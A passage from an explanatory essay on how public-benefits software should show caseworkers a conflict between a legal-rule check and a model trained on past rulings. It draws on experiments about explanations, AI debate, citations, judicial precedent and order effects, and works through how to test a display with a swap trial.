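Explanations raised accuracy by 2.9 points, again because people followed right recommendations more often. Explanations did not measurably change how often people overrode wrong ones. The average accuracy of the four groups ranged from 61.8% with only the recommendation to 66.9% with the parts and explanations. Anyone who had accepted every recommendation would have scored about 75%.

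The evidence on wrong recommendations comes from only eight adverts where the parts agreed and eight where they disagreed. The difference between the two groups is clear, but its exact size could depend on which adverts were used.

### Why agreement persuaded and disagreement didn't

It usually makes sense to trust a recommendation more when two sources support it. Mishra and colleagues designed their study so that agreement was uninformative for these adverts, and participants couldn't discover this because they got no feedback.

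The rule is less reasonable when the sources aren't independent, and both assessments here came from the same language model. Mishra and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Yousif and colleagues in which people made this mistake. When sources that relied on one another agreed, people counted each as separate support, although they had learned beforehand that they shouldn't. In the benefits office, the rule component and the model will agree on most routine claims. If both read the same mistyped date, officers who see two matching outputs may be less likely to catch the error than officers who see only one output.

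The lack of reaction to disagreement is harder to interpret. The recommendation had only two possible values, so when two assessments conflicted, it always matched one of them. Participants therefore saw two labels that agreed and one that didn't. They could also have assumed that the combined assessment already accounted for the conflict.

Mishra and colleagues offer other explanations. The participants hadn't been told what a disagreement meant. The photo assessments also tended to favour a reasonable price, so participants may not have taken it very seriously when one disagreed. The researchers didn't record whether participants looked at the separate assessments at all.

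Lu and colleagues found the reverse: people reacted strongly when the second opinion disagreed with the AI, but didn't rely on the AI more when it agreed. The second opinion came from a separate adviser, and nobody had combined it with the AI's answer into an overall verdict. The late benefits claim is closer to their experiment than to the used-car case because the officer sees "refuse, section 12" and "allow, 0.82" with no combined recommendation. The officer therefore probably can't ignore the conflict so easily.

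### Three suggestions for the display

Mishra and colleagues make three design suggestions, none of which they tested. The first is to show the separate assessments only when they conflict, so that agreement can't falsely reassure reviewers. This would probably work for a while, but reviewers who know how the software works would soon realise that the assessments agree whenever none are shown. Participants in *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* similarly learned to draw conclusions from the mere presence of advice.

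The second suggestion is to state what a disagreement means for the system's reliability. For example, an officer might read that when the two components conflict, tribunals have upheld the rule component's answer in 60 of 100 appeals. This would give the officer a reason to react, but the office would have to collect the figure, and appealed cases may differ from the rest. Disagreement might also turn out to make no difference to reliability, as in the used-car experiment, and an accurate notice would then have to state that.

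The third is to explain the conflict itself instead of presenting each component's case separately. A related idea is the *contrastive explanation*, which explains why one option was chosen over another and leaves out whatever they have in common. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 628 people who made decisions about exercise recommendations. One model chose an answer, and another predicted what a typical person would choose. The explanation covered only the differences between the two answers.

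People who read these explanations became better at making the decisions alone than people who read ordinary one-sided explanations, and their decisions with the AI were no less accurate. Explanations that used a random alternative instead of the predicted one seemed to teach people less, although the difference was only marginally significant. Buçinca and colleagues also tried asking people for their own answer first and contrasting the AI's choice with that, which worked about as well but made people feel less competent and less in control.

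These explanations still support the AI's choice, so an office would need a more neutral version for a conflict case. For the late claim, the screen could show that the rule component applied the 30-day limit and that the model learned from past rulings. It couldn't show that the model allowed for the hospital stay, because that would be a guess.

### Two AI advocates

Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They hoped lies would be harder to defend than to expose, so that a judge who couldn't work out the answer alone could still tell which debater was right. Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for an answer that is right half the time.

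Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had 68 judges assess factual claims about COVID-19, such as that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones. Half of the judges held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. Judges gave a first answer, spent three rounds questioning either one or two GPT-4o advocates that could cite scientific sources, and then answered again. They completed 448 sessions with one advocate and 448 with two.

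Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people across five experiments for *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Each person judged only one question, which was about little-known facts in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic passenger aircraft. The researchers arranged for about half to begin with a false belief about the general topic. Claude Opus 4.5 played the advocates.

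| Study | Format | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | single advocate | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | single advocate | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In both studies, people's answers improved after a debate but not after hearing one advocate. In the COVID-19 study, debate mainly kept people from abandoning right answers. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of sessions with a single advocate, compared with 8.6% with debate. Their final accuracy was 15.2 points higher with debate. Among sceptical judges, the advantage was 4.7 points and not statistically significant, partly because they also improved with a single advocate.

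A single advocate that is wrong half the time is a weak baseline, though. By Rahman and colleagues' figures, judges ended up right in about 84% of sessions when the single advocate argued for the truth and 37% when it argued against it. If judges reacted the same way to a better adviser, one that was right more than about 70% of the time would lead to higher accuracy than the debate did. Most institutions' software is presumably right more often than that over a whole caseload, but its accuracy in conflict cases may be much closer to 50%. A debate has the best chance of beating a single recommendation in those cases.

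The improvement in the 2026 study is weak evidence that debate helps. The percentages imply that 92 people judged a debate. Their accuracy started below 50%, so a debate that confused them into guessing would also have raised it to about 50%. Their final accuracy of 57.6% is above 50%, but with so few people the difference could be chance. The gap between this result and the 48.8% accuracy after a single advocate is also within sampling error.

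Carro and colleagues got better results by combining judges. When small groups voted after reading a debate, with each vote weighted by the person's confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the question after the debate did not help, with accuracy at 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Among all those who had read a debate on their question, with or without a later discussion, 74.0% of people who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right, compared with 61.3% overall. An office could therefore send cases to a second officer when the first is unsure.

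Debate improved accuracy less reliably when an AI replaced the human judge. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although this drop was not quite statistically significant.

### When there is no fact to settle

All of these experiments score people against a known answer. Some conflicts between a rule and a learned judgment also have a correct answer. The rule component may have misread a date, or its programmers may have left out an exception in the benefits law. One of the two outputs is then wrong, and an advocate can point to the page that proves it.

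Even for such questions, debate seems to help reliably only when the debaters have information that the judge lacks. Reviewing earlier experiments, Carro and colleagues report that debate beat a single advocate when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. Without that advantage, it didn't consistently do better than judges who answered directly. A benefits officer can open the whole file, so a debate about a short claim may add little. It could help more with a file of several hundred pages, where a debater with a reason to search might find a hospital letter that the officer would have missed.

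The late claim may contain no such error. One advocate would say that it arrived on day 41, after the 30-day limit, and the other would say that the claimant spent 21 of those 41 days in hospital. Both statements would be true, and the officer would still have to decide how much the hospital stay should count against a fixed limit. Irving and colleagues' argument for debate gives no reason to expect the better ruling to win here, because neither side has a lie to expose.

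One-sided arguments seem to strongly influence people on questions like this, judging by the earlier experiments with proposal screeners and specialists who analysed data. Neither experiment tested what happens when people also hear the other side.

The most relevant clue comes from the dissenting-explanations study, where people who saw two opposed arguments agreed with the main model about as often as people who saw neither. If the same happened with the late claim, hearing both sides would undo the push from hearing only one, but it wouldn't lead the officer to a correct answer. The two arguments would also have to be about equally persuasive. In the hotel study, both sides used highlighted words, but in the benefits office one side has a numbered section of a law and the other has a probability of 0.82, so they may not be equally persuasive.

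## Does a cited rule carry more weight with reviewers than a learned judgment?

For the late benefits claim, the officer's screen shows "refuse, section 12" and "allow, 0.82". The first output seems final because section 12 is law, and anyone can look up its 30-day limit, count the days and reach a decision. But the people who drafted that limit may not have thought of a claimant who spends three weeks in hospital. Although the score has no text to look up, it draws on real rulings, including some on situations the drafters never imagined.

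The closest experiments compare kinds of explanation, add references to answers, or test whether judges follow precedent. None of them shows reviewers a binding rule and a model's score that point to different decisions, so any answer about which would have more influence in that situation is an inference.

### What the score reports

A model trained on past rulings predicts what officers would do, which may differ from what they should do. Because of this difference, Koshy, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Venire*, use predictions to identify cases that several people should decide together. Their tool is for volunteer moderators on Reddit, who remove comments that break a community's rules. A model predicts how each moderator on the team would rule, and the tool suggests a vote among several moderators when it expects them to disagree. In two earlier studies, people who judged the same comment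 disagreed 13% and 23% of the time.

Koshy and colleagues treat these decisions as purely subjective. On that view, the model is right only if it predicts what moderators prefer, and it has no information that the moderator lacks. They conclude that a rational moderator should use its output only to predict how others would rule, and should ignore it when forming their own opinion of the comment.

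The argument is weaker for decisions that have a right answer. Suppose each officer is right 70% of the time about whether the law excuses a delay, and their errors are independent. A majority of five officers would then be right about 84% of the time, so what most colleagues would do is evidence about the law. If they all misread the law in the same way, their agreement isn't evidence of what it says. Even when there is no right answer, an officer may want to consider the score for consistency, because claimants shouldn't lose benefits just because they were assigned an unusually strict officer.

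The tool can make decisions more consistent without assuming the model is correct. In a simulation, one person judged each comment. A second person reviewed the comments where the first differed most from the majority view the model predicted, and a third broke ties. Sending just over 30% of comments for extra review brought decisions about as close to the actual majority view as sending all of them. With a smaller dataset and a real community rule, reaching that point took about 60%.

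Six moderators also tried the tool while thinking aloud. Five said the predictions influenced whether they called for a vote, and three said the predictions didn't sway their own view of the comment. Koshy and colleagues acknowledge that people can be biased without noticing.

A single score can also hide whether officers disagree. A score of 0.82 could mean that 82% of officers would allow this particular claim, in which case two officers chosen at random would rule differently about 30% of the time (2 × 0.82 × 0.18). It could also mean that officers agree on every claim, but refuse 18 in 100 of those that look like this one because of something in the file that the model doesn't use. In the second case, the officer should look for that missing information.

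The score also doesn't show how many cases it is based on. Nine approvals in 11 similar claims and 902 in 1,100 both come to 0.82. Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2018), in *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases*, cite research showing that people pay too much attention to a percentage like this and too little to the sample size, though they make fewer errors when they see counts.

The review by Kliegr and colleagues concerns rules that a program has learned from data, which combine features of a cited rule and a learned judgment. A program might learn "if a claim is more than 30 days late, refuse" because officers refused 90% of such claims. This rule reads like section 12 but has no legal force. Kliegr and colleagues also warn that readers can find a rule plausible without understanding it.

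### Rules and examples as explanations

*Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) compared rules with past cases as explanations of the same advice. People without diabetes imagined having it and chose whether to take more or less insulin than usual. One group saw only a system's advice. A second group also saw the rule behind it, such as the temperature at which the advice would change. A third group saw the advice with two similar past situations, one where the same advice had been right and one where different advice had been right.

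In the first experiment, with 45 people, those who saw rules were better at naming the fact that decided the advice. They also felt they understood the system better than people without explanations. But they were no better at predicting its advice in new situations, and people's sense of understanding had no measurable relation to their performance.

The second experiment, with 45 other people, used a system that was right two-thirds of the time because some of its thresholds were wrong. Both kinds of explanation made people follow the advice more often, and neither significantly improved their decisions. Van der Waa and colleagues had expected examples to be much more persuasive than rules, but people followed the advice only somewhat more often with examples, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.068). With about 15 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a real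 difference. The effect of rules is also fragile, since it only just reached significance after the researchers excluded one person who had followed a third of the advice.

These results give no evidence that people defer to advice more because its explanation has the form of a rule. However, the rules only described how the system worked, so participants could ignore one without breaking a law, whereas an officer who ignores section 12 might be breaking one.

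In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) came closer to comparing a rule with a score. They asked 220 American clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for imaginary patients. A simulated model recommended a drug and gave a probability of 0.70 to 0.80 that the patient would still be taking it after three months. The recommendation was right two-thirds of the time.

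Some recommendations came with four facts from the patient's history that had supposedly influenced the model. Others came with experts' rules of thumb, such as preferring sedating drugs for patients with insomnia. The placebo explanation was only that the model used the patient's diagnostic codes. Five specialists had rated each drug for each patient as poor (0), fair (0.5) or best (1), and the table shows the average rating of the drugs the clinicians chose. Without a recommendation, the average was 0.357.

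| Explanation | Recommendation right | Recommendation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| facts about the patient | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| experts' rules of thumb | 0.390 | 0.327 |

In one case, the model wrongly recommended a drug ill-suited to a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure. A rule of thumb about such patients could have alerted a clinician to the mistake, whereas a list of facts that influenced the model mostly supports its choice. The average results fit this explanation, since clinicians did worst when a wrong recommendation came with facts about the patient. That was the only combination in which they did significantly worse than with no recommendation.

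That doesn't show that the rules of thumb protected anyone. Judging by the confidence intervals, the gap between 0.327 and 0.262 falls just short of statistical significance, even before correction for multiple comparisons. The placebo also did nearly as well as the rules of thumb, although it contained nothing that could reveal an error.

### References that people don't check

A citation to "section 12" may influence an officer who never opens that section. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions each and rate their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. The answers had no references, one reference or five. For some participants, the references were random links taken from answers to other people's questions.

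People trusted answers more when they included references, even random ones, though relevant references increased trust more. Five references had no more effect than one. Participants checked the references for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or about 10%. Hovering over a reference number to see the web address counted as checking, so participants may have read the sources even less often.

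When people checked random references, they trusted the answer about as much as people trusted answers with no references (7.55 and 7.73 out of 10). They may have noticed that the links were irrelevant, or they may have checked because they already had doubts. Trust was lower for checked answers generally, and Ding and colleagues favour the second explanation for this. The experiment measured stated trust, not whether people acted on the answers.

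A rule component is unlikely to cite a random law, but it could cite the right section and miss an exception two paragraphs later. An officer who reads the whole section would find the exception. The citation makes the section easy to find, but it may also reassure an officer who doesn't read it.

### Judges, precedent and sympathy

Legal scholars have long argued about how far rules determine what judges do. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes the two sides as formalists, who apply legal rules strictly, and realists, who are also influenced by considerations such as fairness or sympathy.

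*Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016) reports an experiment in which US federal judges had 55 minutes to decide an appeal from an international tribunal. The researchers varied whether a weak precedent supported the lower court's decision and whether the defendant was sympathetic. Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more, but it had no detectable effect, while the rate at which judges upheld the decision differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. In their written reasons, the judges discussed the precedent and never mentioned the defendant's characteristics.

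Only 31 judges took part, so if the 45 percent means percentage points, about seven judges account for the whole difference. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024) reports the opposite result for 91 students from elite American law schools who decided the same case. The precedent influenced them, but sympathy didn't.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the case to the language model GPT-4o. Like the students, it followed precedent regardless of sympathy, and changing its instructions didn't make it decide more like the judges. Newer models have replaced GPT-4o and may behave differently. But if an office used a similar language model as a second opinion on its rule component, the two might agree simply because both follow the text.

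Later experiments also found that precedent had little effect, but they cast doubt on the effect of sympathy. In *Judges in the Lab*, Spamann (2021) found no effect of precedent among 299 judges from seven countries. In *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges a car accident case and found no effect of sympathy, and at best weak evidence that the law affected their decisions.

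Klerman and Spamann (2024) studied how judges decided a case that depended on which state's law applied. Wyoming has a fixed rule that the law of the place where the accident happened applies, and judges who decided the case there followed it about 77% of the time. In South Dakota, which has an open-ended standard, the figure was under 50%. A clear rule may therefore influence judges more than a weak precedent does, though nearly a quarter of the judges didn't follow the clear rule.

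These results also matter for learned judgments, because a model trained on rulings can pick up influences that never appear in the written reasons. A model trained on the decisions of the 31 judges could learn to favour sympathetic defendants, while one trained on their written opinions would see mostly discussion of precedent. In the benefits office, the score of 0.82 might partly reflect officers' sympathy for people who have been ill. The score would be the same whether one called that sympathy a bias or a correction to a rule that is too strict.

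### Agreement for the wrong reasons

An officer who wants to allow the claim because of the hospital stay may welcome "allow, 0.82" even if the model produced it for an unrelated reason. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) studied how much people care about an adviser's reasons when they agree or disagree with its decision. They used a questionnaire to measure the values of 121 people and showed them eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's birthday or prepare for a presentation at work.

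Three AI advisers replied to each dilemma. The first recommended the option that the participant's values favoured and argued from those values. The second recommended the same option but argued from the competing value. The third argued from the participant's values for the opposite option. When deciding whom to ask, participants chose the third adviser 40% of the time, the first 31% and the second 29%. Park and colleagues conclude that people may want alternatives grounded in their own values.

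A simpler explanation is that some participants may have chosen the third adviser because they preferred its recommendation. It was the only one to recommend the opposite option, and the researchers inferred which option people favoured from the questionnaire without asking them. The other two advisers made the same recommendation, so comparing them is a better test of whether reasons mattered. People chose them about equally often. When an adviser recommended what their values favoured, people didn't seem to care much whether it shared their reasons.

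The preference for the third adviser weakened when participants chose advisers for new tasks without seeing their recommendations, and no adviser was clearly ahead. Participants also became less willing to use any adviser as its role grew. They chose no adviser 12% of the time when the adviser's task was to give advice, and 38% of the time when it would act for them. The study measured which adviser people would choose, not whether advice changed their decisions.

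### Which output would officers follow?

If these findings carry over to the benefits office, the cited rule probably has an advantage, and not only because of its wording. The officer can quote section 12 in a refusal letter, but "0.82" gives a claimant or tribunal no reasons to examine. The Kentucky bail decisions suggested that an official recommendation may also protect the person who follows it from blame. Judges in a laboratory don't need this protection, so they may be more willing to depart from the law than officers would be at work.

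Officers could easily confuse the authority of the law with the reliability of the software. Section 12 binds them whether or not the rule component cites it. The component adds only the conclusion that section 12 applies to this case and requires refusal. That conclusion deserves only as much trust as the component's record on similar cases justifies, including cases with exceptions.

The officer's experience may also matter. If newer officers resemble the law students and experienced officers resemble the judges, newer officers would be more willing to follow the rule. They might also rely more on the score, since moderators told Koshy and colleagues that the model's predictions helped them learn a community's norms where its written rules were vague.

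Reviewers' attitudes to machine learning could matter even more. In the antidepressant experiment, clinicians who said they weren't at all familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who said they were extremely familiar with it. The more familiar clinicians were also more confident and less accurate, and they rated the recommendations as more useful despite following them less.

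## How can a conflict between a rule and a learned judgment be shown without settling it in advance?

An office that wants its officers to see both "refuse, section 12" and "allow, 0.82" still has to choose the wording, the order and the buttons. Suppose its designers settle on this screen for the late claim:

> **Recommended: refuse.** Violates section 12. Model disagrees (0.82).
>
> (•) Refuse Allow

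The designers have already settled most of the conflict by making the rule component's output the system's recommendation and the model's output only an objection to it. The office could still claim that it discloses the conflict, since both outputs appear, but officers may pay little attention to an objection presented this way. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, disagreement between the separate assessments had no effect on people who also saw a combined recommendation.

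"Violates section 12" also goes beyond what the rule component established, which is only that 41 is more than 30. The law requires refusal only if no exception applies, and the component may never have checked for one. The screen doesn't show what 0.82 measures, and it leaves out the hospital stay.

The preselected button makes refusing slightly easier than allowing. None of the experiments described so far isolated the effect of a preselected answer, so we don't know how large it is here. But small obstacles may matter, as they may have for Kentucky's judges, who had to give a short reason for rejecting a recommendation.

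### A display that leaves the question open

To write a better display, we need to know more about the invented law. Suppose that, two paragraphs after the 30-day limit, section 12 lets officers accept a late claim "for good cause", and that the law doesn't define good cause. The first screen could then give the facts and the question:

> The claimant's job ended on day 0. The claim arrived on day 41. The claimant spent 21 of those days in hospital (letter, page 3). Section 12 sets a limit of 30 days. Officers may accept a later claim for good cause.
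>
> Does section 12 require the office to refuse this claim?
>
> Your provisional view: yes no not sure yet
>
> Main reason: ______

After the officer records a view, a second screen shows the two outputs in the same form.

| | Section 12 check | Past-rulings model |
|---|---|---|
| Result | refuse | allow |
| Source | section 12, quoted in full with its exception | earlier rulings by this office's officers |
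| Purpose | the limit lets the office check claims while employers still have the records | the model predicts how an officer would rule |
| Meaning of the result | the claim arrived 11 days after the limit | officers allowed 82 of 100 past claims with this score |
| What it can't know | whether the hospital stay is good cause | whether the past rulings were lawful |

Two late claims from people who had been in hospital appear below the table. Officers allowed one and refused the other, and each is shown with the deciding officer's written reasons. The reviewing officer then chooses "allow", "refuse" or "find out more first", none of which is preselected. To choose the last option, the officer must name the missing fact, who can supply it, and by when.

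### Which past claims are similar?

The count of 82 in 100 is less neutral than it looks, because most of those claims arrived on time. In the example from the first section, only ten were late, and officers allowed two of them. Suppose three of the ten late claimants had been in hospital, and the two whose claims were allowed were among them.

| Past claims that scored 0.82 | Allowed |
|---|---|
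| all | 82 of 100 |
| late | 2 of 10 |
| late, with a hospital stay | 2 of 3 |

The approval rate is 82%, 20% or 67%, depending on which claims count as similar. A designer who shows only one of these figures has largely decided the case. The 67% comes from the most relevant group, but that group is also the smallest, and its two approvals in three claims are compatible with a true approval rate anywhere from about 9% to 99%. The display should therefore show all three results as counts, because people tend to overlook how few cases a percentage represents.

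The two example claims have a similar problem. One approval next to one refusal suggests that officers are evenly divided, even if they refuse nine such claims in ten. Choosing the examples by a fixed rule, such as the most recent of each kind, would prevent the designer from picking a sympathetic approval and a dull refusal, but it wouldn't correct the impression of balance. The numbers of approvals and refusals therefore need to be next to the examples.

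### What the choices cost

The facts come first because Wang and colleagues found that an AI summary of product reviews influenced people less when they had already read some reviews. The drawback is that a person or a program has to choose which facts go on the first screen. Omitting the hospital stay from that screen would probably do more harm than any wording on the second. The reference to page 3 should open the letter in the same window, because people who have a summary tend to consult the documents less.

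The evidence for recording a provisional view is weaker, because experiments that had people decide before seeing the outputs had mixed results. The main benefit may be the record itself, since without it the office can't tell whether the outputs changed the officer's mind. But deciding twice takes time, and officers may cling to a view once they have written it down. The "not sure yet" button might make them less likely to do so, but this is a guess.

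Leaving out the overall recommendation also makes reviews take longer, as it did in Benk and Miller's experiment. Officers lose useful guidance too if one of the two sources is right much more often when they conflict. An office that knows from appeals how often each source was right in conflict cases should put those figures in the table, so that giving both sources the same layout doesn't imply that they are equally reliable.

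The display quotes section 12 in full because people rarely follow references. If it only cited the section, officers would probably not read the good-cause exception. However, officers who see the same paragraphs 20 times a day will soon stop reading them, so the office might highlight the exception. Highlighting would draw attention to an argument for the claimant, so the office would have to test whether it biases the rulings.

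The model's column gives no reasons for its result. A language model could easily write some, which would make the two columns look more alike. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, argue against explanations that engineers add to an opaque model afterwards. These explanations usually come from a second, simpler model that approximates the first. If the second model were completely faithful to the first, the first would no longer be opaque and nobody would need the second. So the explanation is either unfaithful or its faithfulness is unknown. Afroogh and colleagues would rather have experts test a system's outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes.

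This argument seems too sweeping, because an approximation can be useful if someone has measured how good it is. For the late claim, though, a sentence such as "the model took account of the hospital stay" would be a guess, and officers might well believe it. Omitting it leaves the rule's column with reasons and the model's without, which may add to the advantage that a cited rule probably already has. The written reasons in the two example claims partly make up for this. Officers actually gave these reasons, although they may have left out motives such as sympathy.

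The row on the information unavailable to each source probably isn't enough by itself, because the AI's reasoning swayed participants in the hiring experiment even though they knew what information the AI lacked.

Choosing "Find out more first" is hard on a claimant who has no income while the office makes enquiries. Officers could also use it to put off an awkward decision, so they have to name the missing fact and a date. All these design choices draw on separate experiments, mostly on other tasks, and the complete display might not work as the results for its parts suggest.

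### A procedure that starts with evidence

A similar procedure already exists in research on content moderation. For *RuleSafe-VL*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 2,166 image-text combinations to test whether AI models can apply social media platforms' rules on nudity, dangerous behaviour and injury. To label these cases correctly, they gave annotators a worksheet designed to delay the verdict.

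Annotators first record what they can observe in the image and the text. They then mark which rules apply, cite the evidence for each one, and check whether those rules together lead to only one outcome. If missing context could change the outcome, they label the case *underdetermined* and give no verdict until they receive that context, for example that the audience is children or that the purpose is medical.

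The third step requires a map of how the rules interact. One rule may override another, determine whether it applies, or change how strict it is, and some rules operate independently. In the benefits law, the good-cause clause overrides the 30-day limit. An officer following the worksheet would record the dates and the hospital stay, mark both provisions as relevant, and find that they don't yet give a single answer. If the officer still needed to know whether the claimant was well enough to file from hospital, they would choose "find out more first".

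Mapping how the rules interact also takes judgment. Two experts who classified the interactions independently reached substantial agreement, scoring 0.76 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. They sometimes disagreed about whether one rule overrode another or only changed how strict it was. Two lawyers might similarly disagree about how far "good cause" reaches, so the office should settle the wording of that part of the display before any particular claim depends on it.

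In RuleSafe-VL, Lu and colleagues also used AI models to find difficult cases. Two models each labelled every case twice, and any disagreement among the four answers sent the case to an expert. The experts had to justify their labels from the rules and the evidence, regardless of the majority AI answer. They changed at least part of the label in 440 of 1,161 disputed cases, so a vote among the models would have been a poor substitute for their judgment. The researchers also audited 300 cases on which all four answers agreed to look for shared errors. A benefits office should likewise audit claims on which the rule component and the model agree, because officers get no warning about those claims.

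The office shouldn't copy all of Lu and colleagues' method. Their experts used the AI answers to locate the point in dispute, so those answers could have influenced them. To avoid this, the benefits display hides both outputs until the officer has recorded a view. Lu and colleagues also removed cases that remained ambiguous after expert review, but the office can't drop a claimant whose case is ambiguous. If the file is complete and the meaning of "good cause" is still open, more facts won't settle the claim, so the officer has to make a ruling and defend it.

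The best of the ten AI models tested scored 64.5 out of 100 at judging whether a file contains enough evidence, compared with 88.9 for human experts. Newer models may do better, but the office would want to see that on its own claims before letting software decide. The researchers didn't compare their worksheet with asking for a verdict alone, so nobody knows how much the extra steps improve decisions.

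### Something has to come first

The second display may not be neutral either. The rule's column is on the left, where most officers will start reading. The wording of the question can also influence them. "Does section 12 require the office to refuse this claim?" encourages officers to look for a reason to refuse, while "Is there good cause to accept this claim?" puts the burden on the claimant.

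The critic is right, and better wording can't completely solve the problem. If the law puts the burden of proof on the claimant, the display should show this openly, and the officer should take it into account. The order of the columns has no legal meaning, so it shouldn't affect the ruling. The office can vary the order at random and measure whether rulings change.

Research on AI judges suggests that a test should vary the labels and the order of the options separately. In *When the Judge Acts* (2026), the AI model Qwen chose between images and picked the first one 44.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% if position had made no difference. When the researchers replaced the letters on the images with meaningless codes, Qwen still picked the first one 51.8% of the time, so neutral labels don't guarantee that order stops mattering.

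Order can also have an effect that doesn't show in the final choice or the reasons given for it. *Tampered ML* (2026) tested whether AI models could tell original machine-learning research from altered versions. Order often changed how confident the models said they were, even when they chose correctly in both orders. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models most visibly affected by order, still identified the relevant flaw in 92% of the cases the researchers checked. Officers may respond to order quite differently from language models, but anyone testing them should still record their confidence as well as their rulings, and shouldn't treat a sensible written reason as proof that order had no influence.

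An office that always shows the rule and the learned judgment in the same order can't correct for the effect of that order later. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey about reviewing code written by people and by AI, always put the question about human code first, so the order may have affected the comparison.

Randomizing the order reveals whether it affects decisions but doesn't remove the effect. Suppose officers refuse 60% of conflict claims when section 12 comes first and 50% when the model comes first. A random order would make refusal depend partly on chance, while a fixed order would affect every claimant the same way but leave the effect undetected. The office could avoid both problems by testing the display on closed claims. If the effect is large, the office could give each conflict claim to two officers who see opposite orders, and send it to a third if they disagree. This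 would at least double the work on those claims.

### A binding rule isn't one opinion among two

A lawyer might object more strongly, because Section 12 is law and the model only predicts what officers do. Giving them equal columns could suggest that officers are free to choose between the law and their colleagues' habits.

The columns can show the rule component's conclusion beside the learned judgment because only the text of section 12 is binding, not the component's conclusion about it. The first screen states the time limit and the officer's power to accept a late claim, before either output appears.

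Who may depart from a rule depends on the law, and this should determine which buttons the officer has. How to describe the conflict is a separate question.

| Who may accept a late claim? | Officer's options | What the conflict is useful for |
|---|---|---|
| the officer, for good cause | allow, refuse, find out more | deciding whether there is good cause |
| only a supervisor | refuse, refer, find out more | deciding whether to refer the claim |
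| nobody | refuse, find out more | checking that the dates are right |

The facts, the text of the rule and the description of the model can stay the same in the first two situations. The lawyer's objection is right in the last one, because if nobody may accept a late claim and the dates are correct, no number of past approvals can justify another. Equal columns would then encourage an unlawful ruling, so the office should show the disagreement only as a reason to check the file.

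Managers should still record such conflicts. If officers allowed two of ten late claims when the law gave them no power to, either they broke the law or they thought it too harsh to apply. The people who supervise officers or draft the law need to know that, even though it can't help this claimant.

The distinction also determines what counts as bias. An officer who refuses more claims because section 12 is in the left column is making an error that the display should correct, but giving section 12 more weight than the score because it is law is not such an error.

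### How to run a swap test

Suppose the office selects 40 closed claims on which the rule component and the model conflicted, and asks 20 officers who haven't seen them to rule on all 40. Each officer sees section 12 first on 20 claims and the model's output first on the other 20. For each claim, ten officers see one order and ten see the other. Both orders then involve the same claims and the same officers, so hard claims or strict officers can't explain a difference in refusal rates between the two orders.

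A separate random draw sets the headings to "Section 12 check" and "Past-rulings model" on half of the screens, and to "Account A" and "Account B" on the other half. Officers will still recognise the sources from the text, so this tests only the effect of the headings. To test the effect of the source, the office would need practice claims in which the same argument comes from the rule component for some officers and from the model for others. It should tell officers that these claims are invented.

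To detect a change in the refusal rate from *p₁* to *p₂*, the office needs about this many independent rulings in each order:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. For a shift from 50% to 60%, the result is 7.84 × 0.49 / 0.01, or 384 rulings in each order. A slightly more exact formula gives 388, so the office should plan for roughly 390. The 20 officers would produce 400 in each order, which at ten minutes a claim would take each of them most of a working day.

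Detecting a smaller shift, from 50% to 55%, requires about 1,560 rulings in each order, so this test would probably miss it. In an office with 1,000 conflict claims a year, that shift would still mean 50 more refusals with one order than with the other.

The formula assumes that every ruling is independent, but rulings by the same officer tend to resemble each other. The problem is worst if each officer sees only one order. The office must then multiply the number of rulings by

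1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where *m* is the number of rulings per officer and ρ measures how similar one officer's rulings are, from 0 to 1. With 20 rulings each and a ρ of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95. The office would need about 760 rulings in each order, from 38 officers per order. Showing every officer both orders avoids most of this increase, because a strict officer is strict in both halves of the test. But officers may also differ in how strongly order affects them, and 20 officers are too few to measure those differences well.

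The refusal rate can stay the same even if individual rulings change. Putting section 12 first might lead to more refusals of some claims and more approvals of others, much as the recommendation in Dane County changed the judge's decisions in both directions. So the office should also compare the two orders claim by claim, though ten rulings per order on each claim will reveal only large differences.

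A display can pass the swap test and still lead to bad rulings. If officers refused every claim, for example, order would make no difference. Where a tribunal has since ruled on the closed claims, the office can compare the officers' rulings with the tribunal's. It should do the same for the first display, to see whether the second improves rulings enough to justify the extra time it takes.

### What EU law requires

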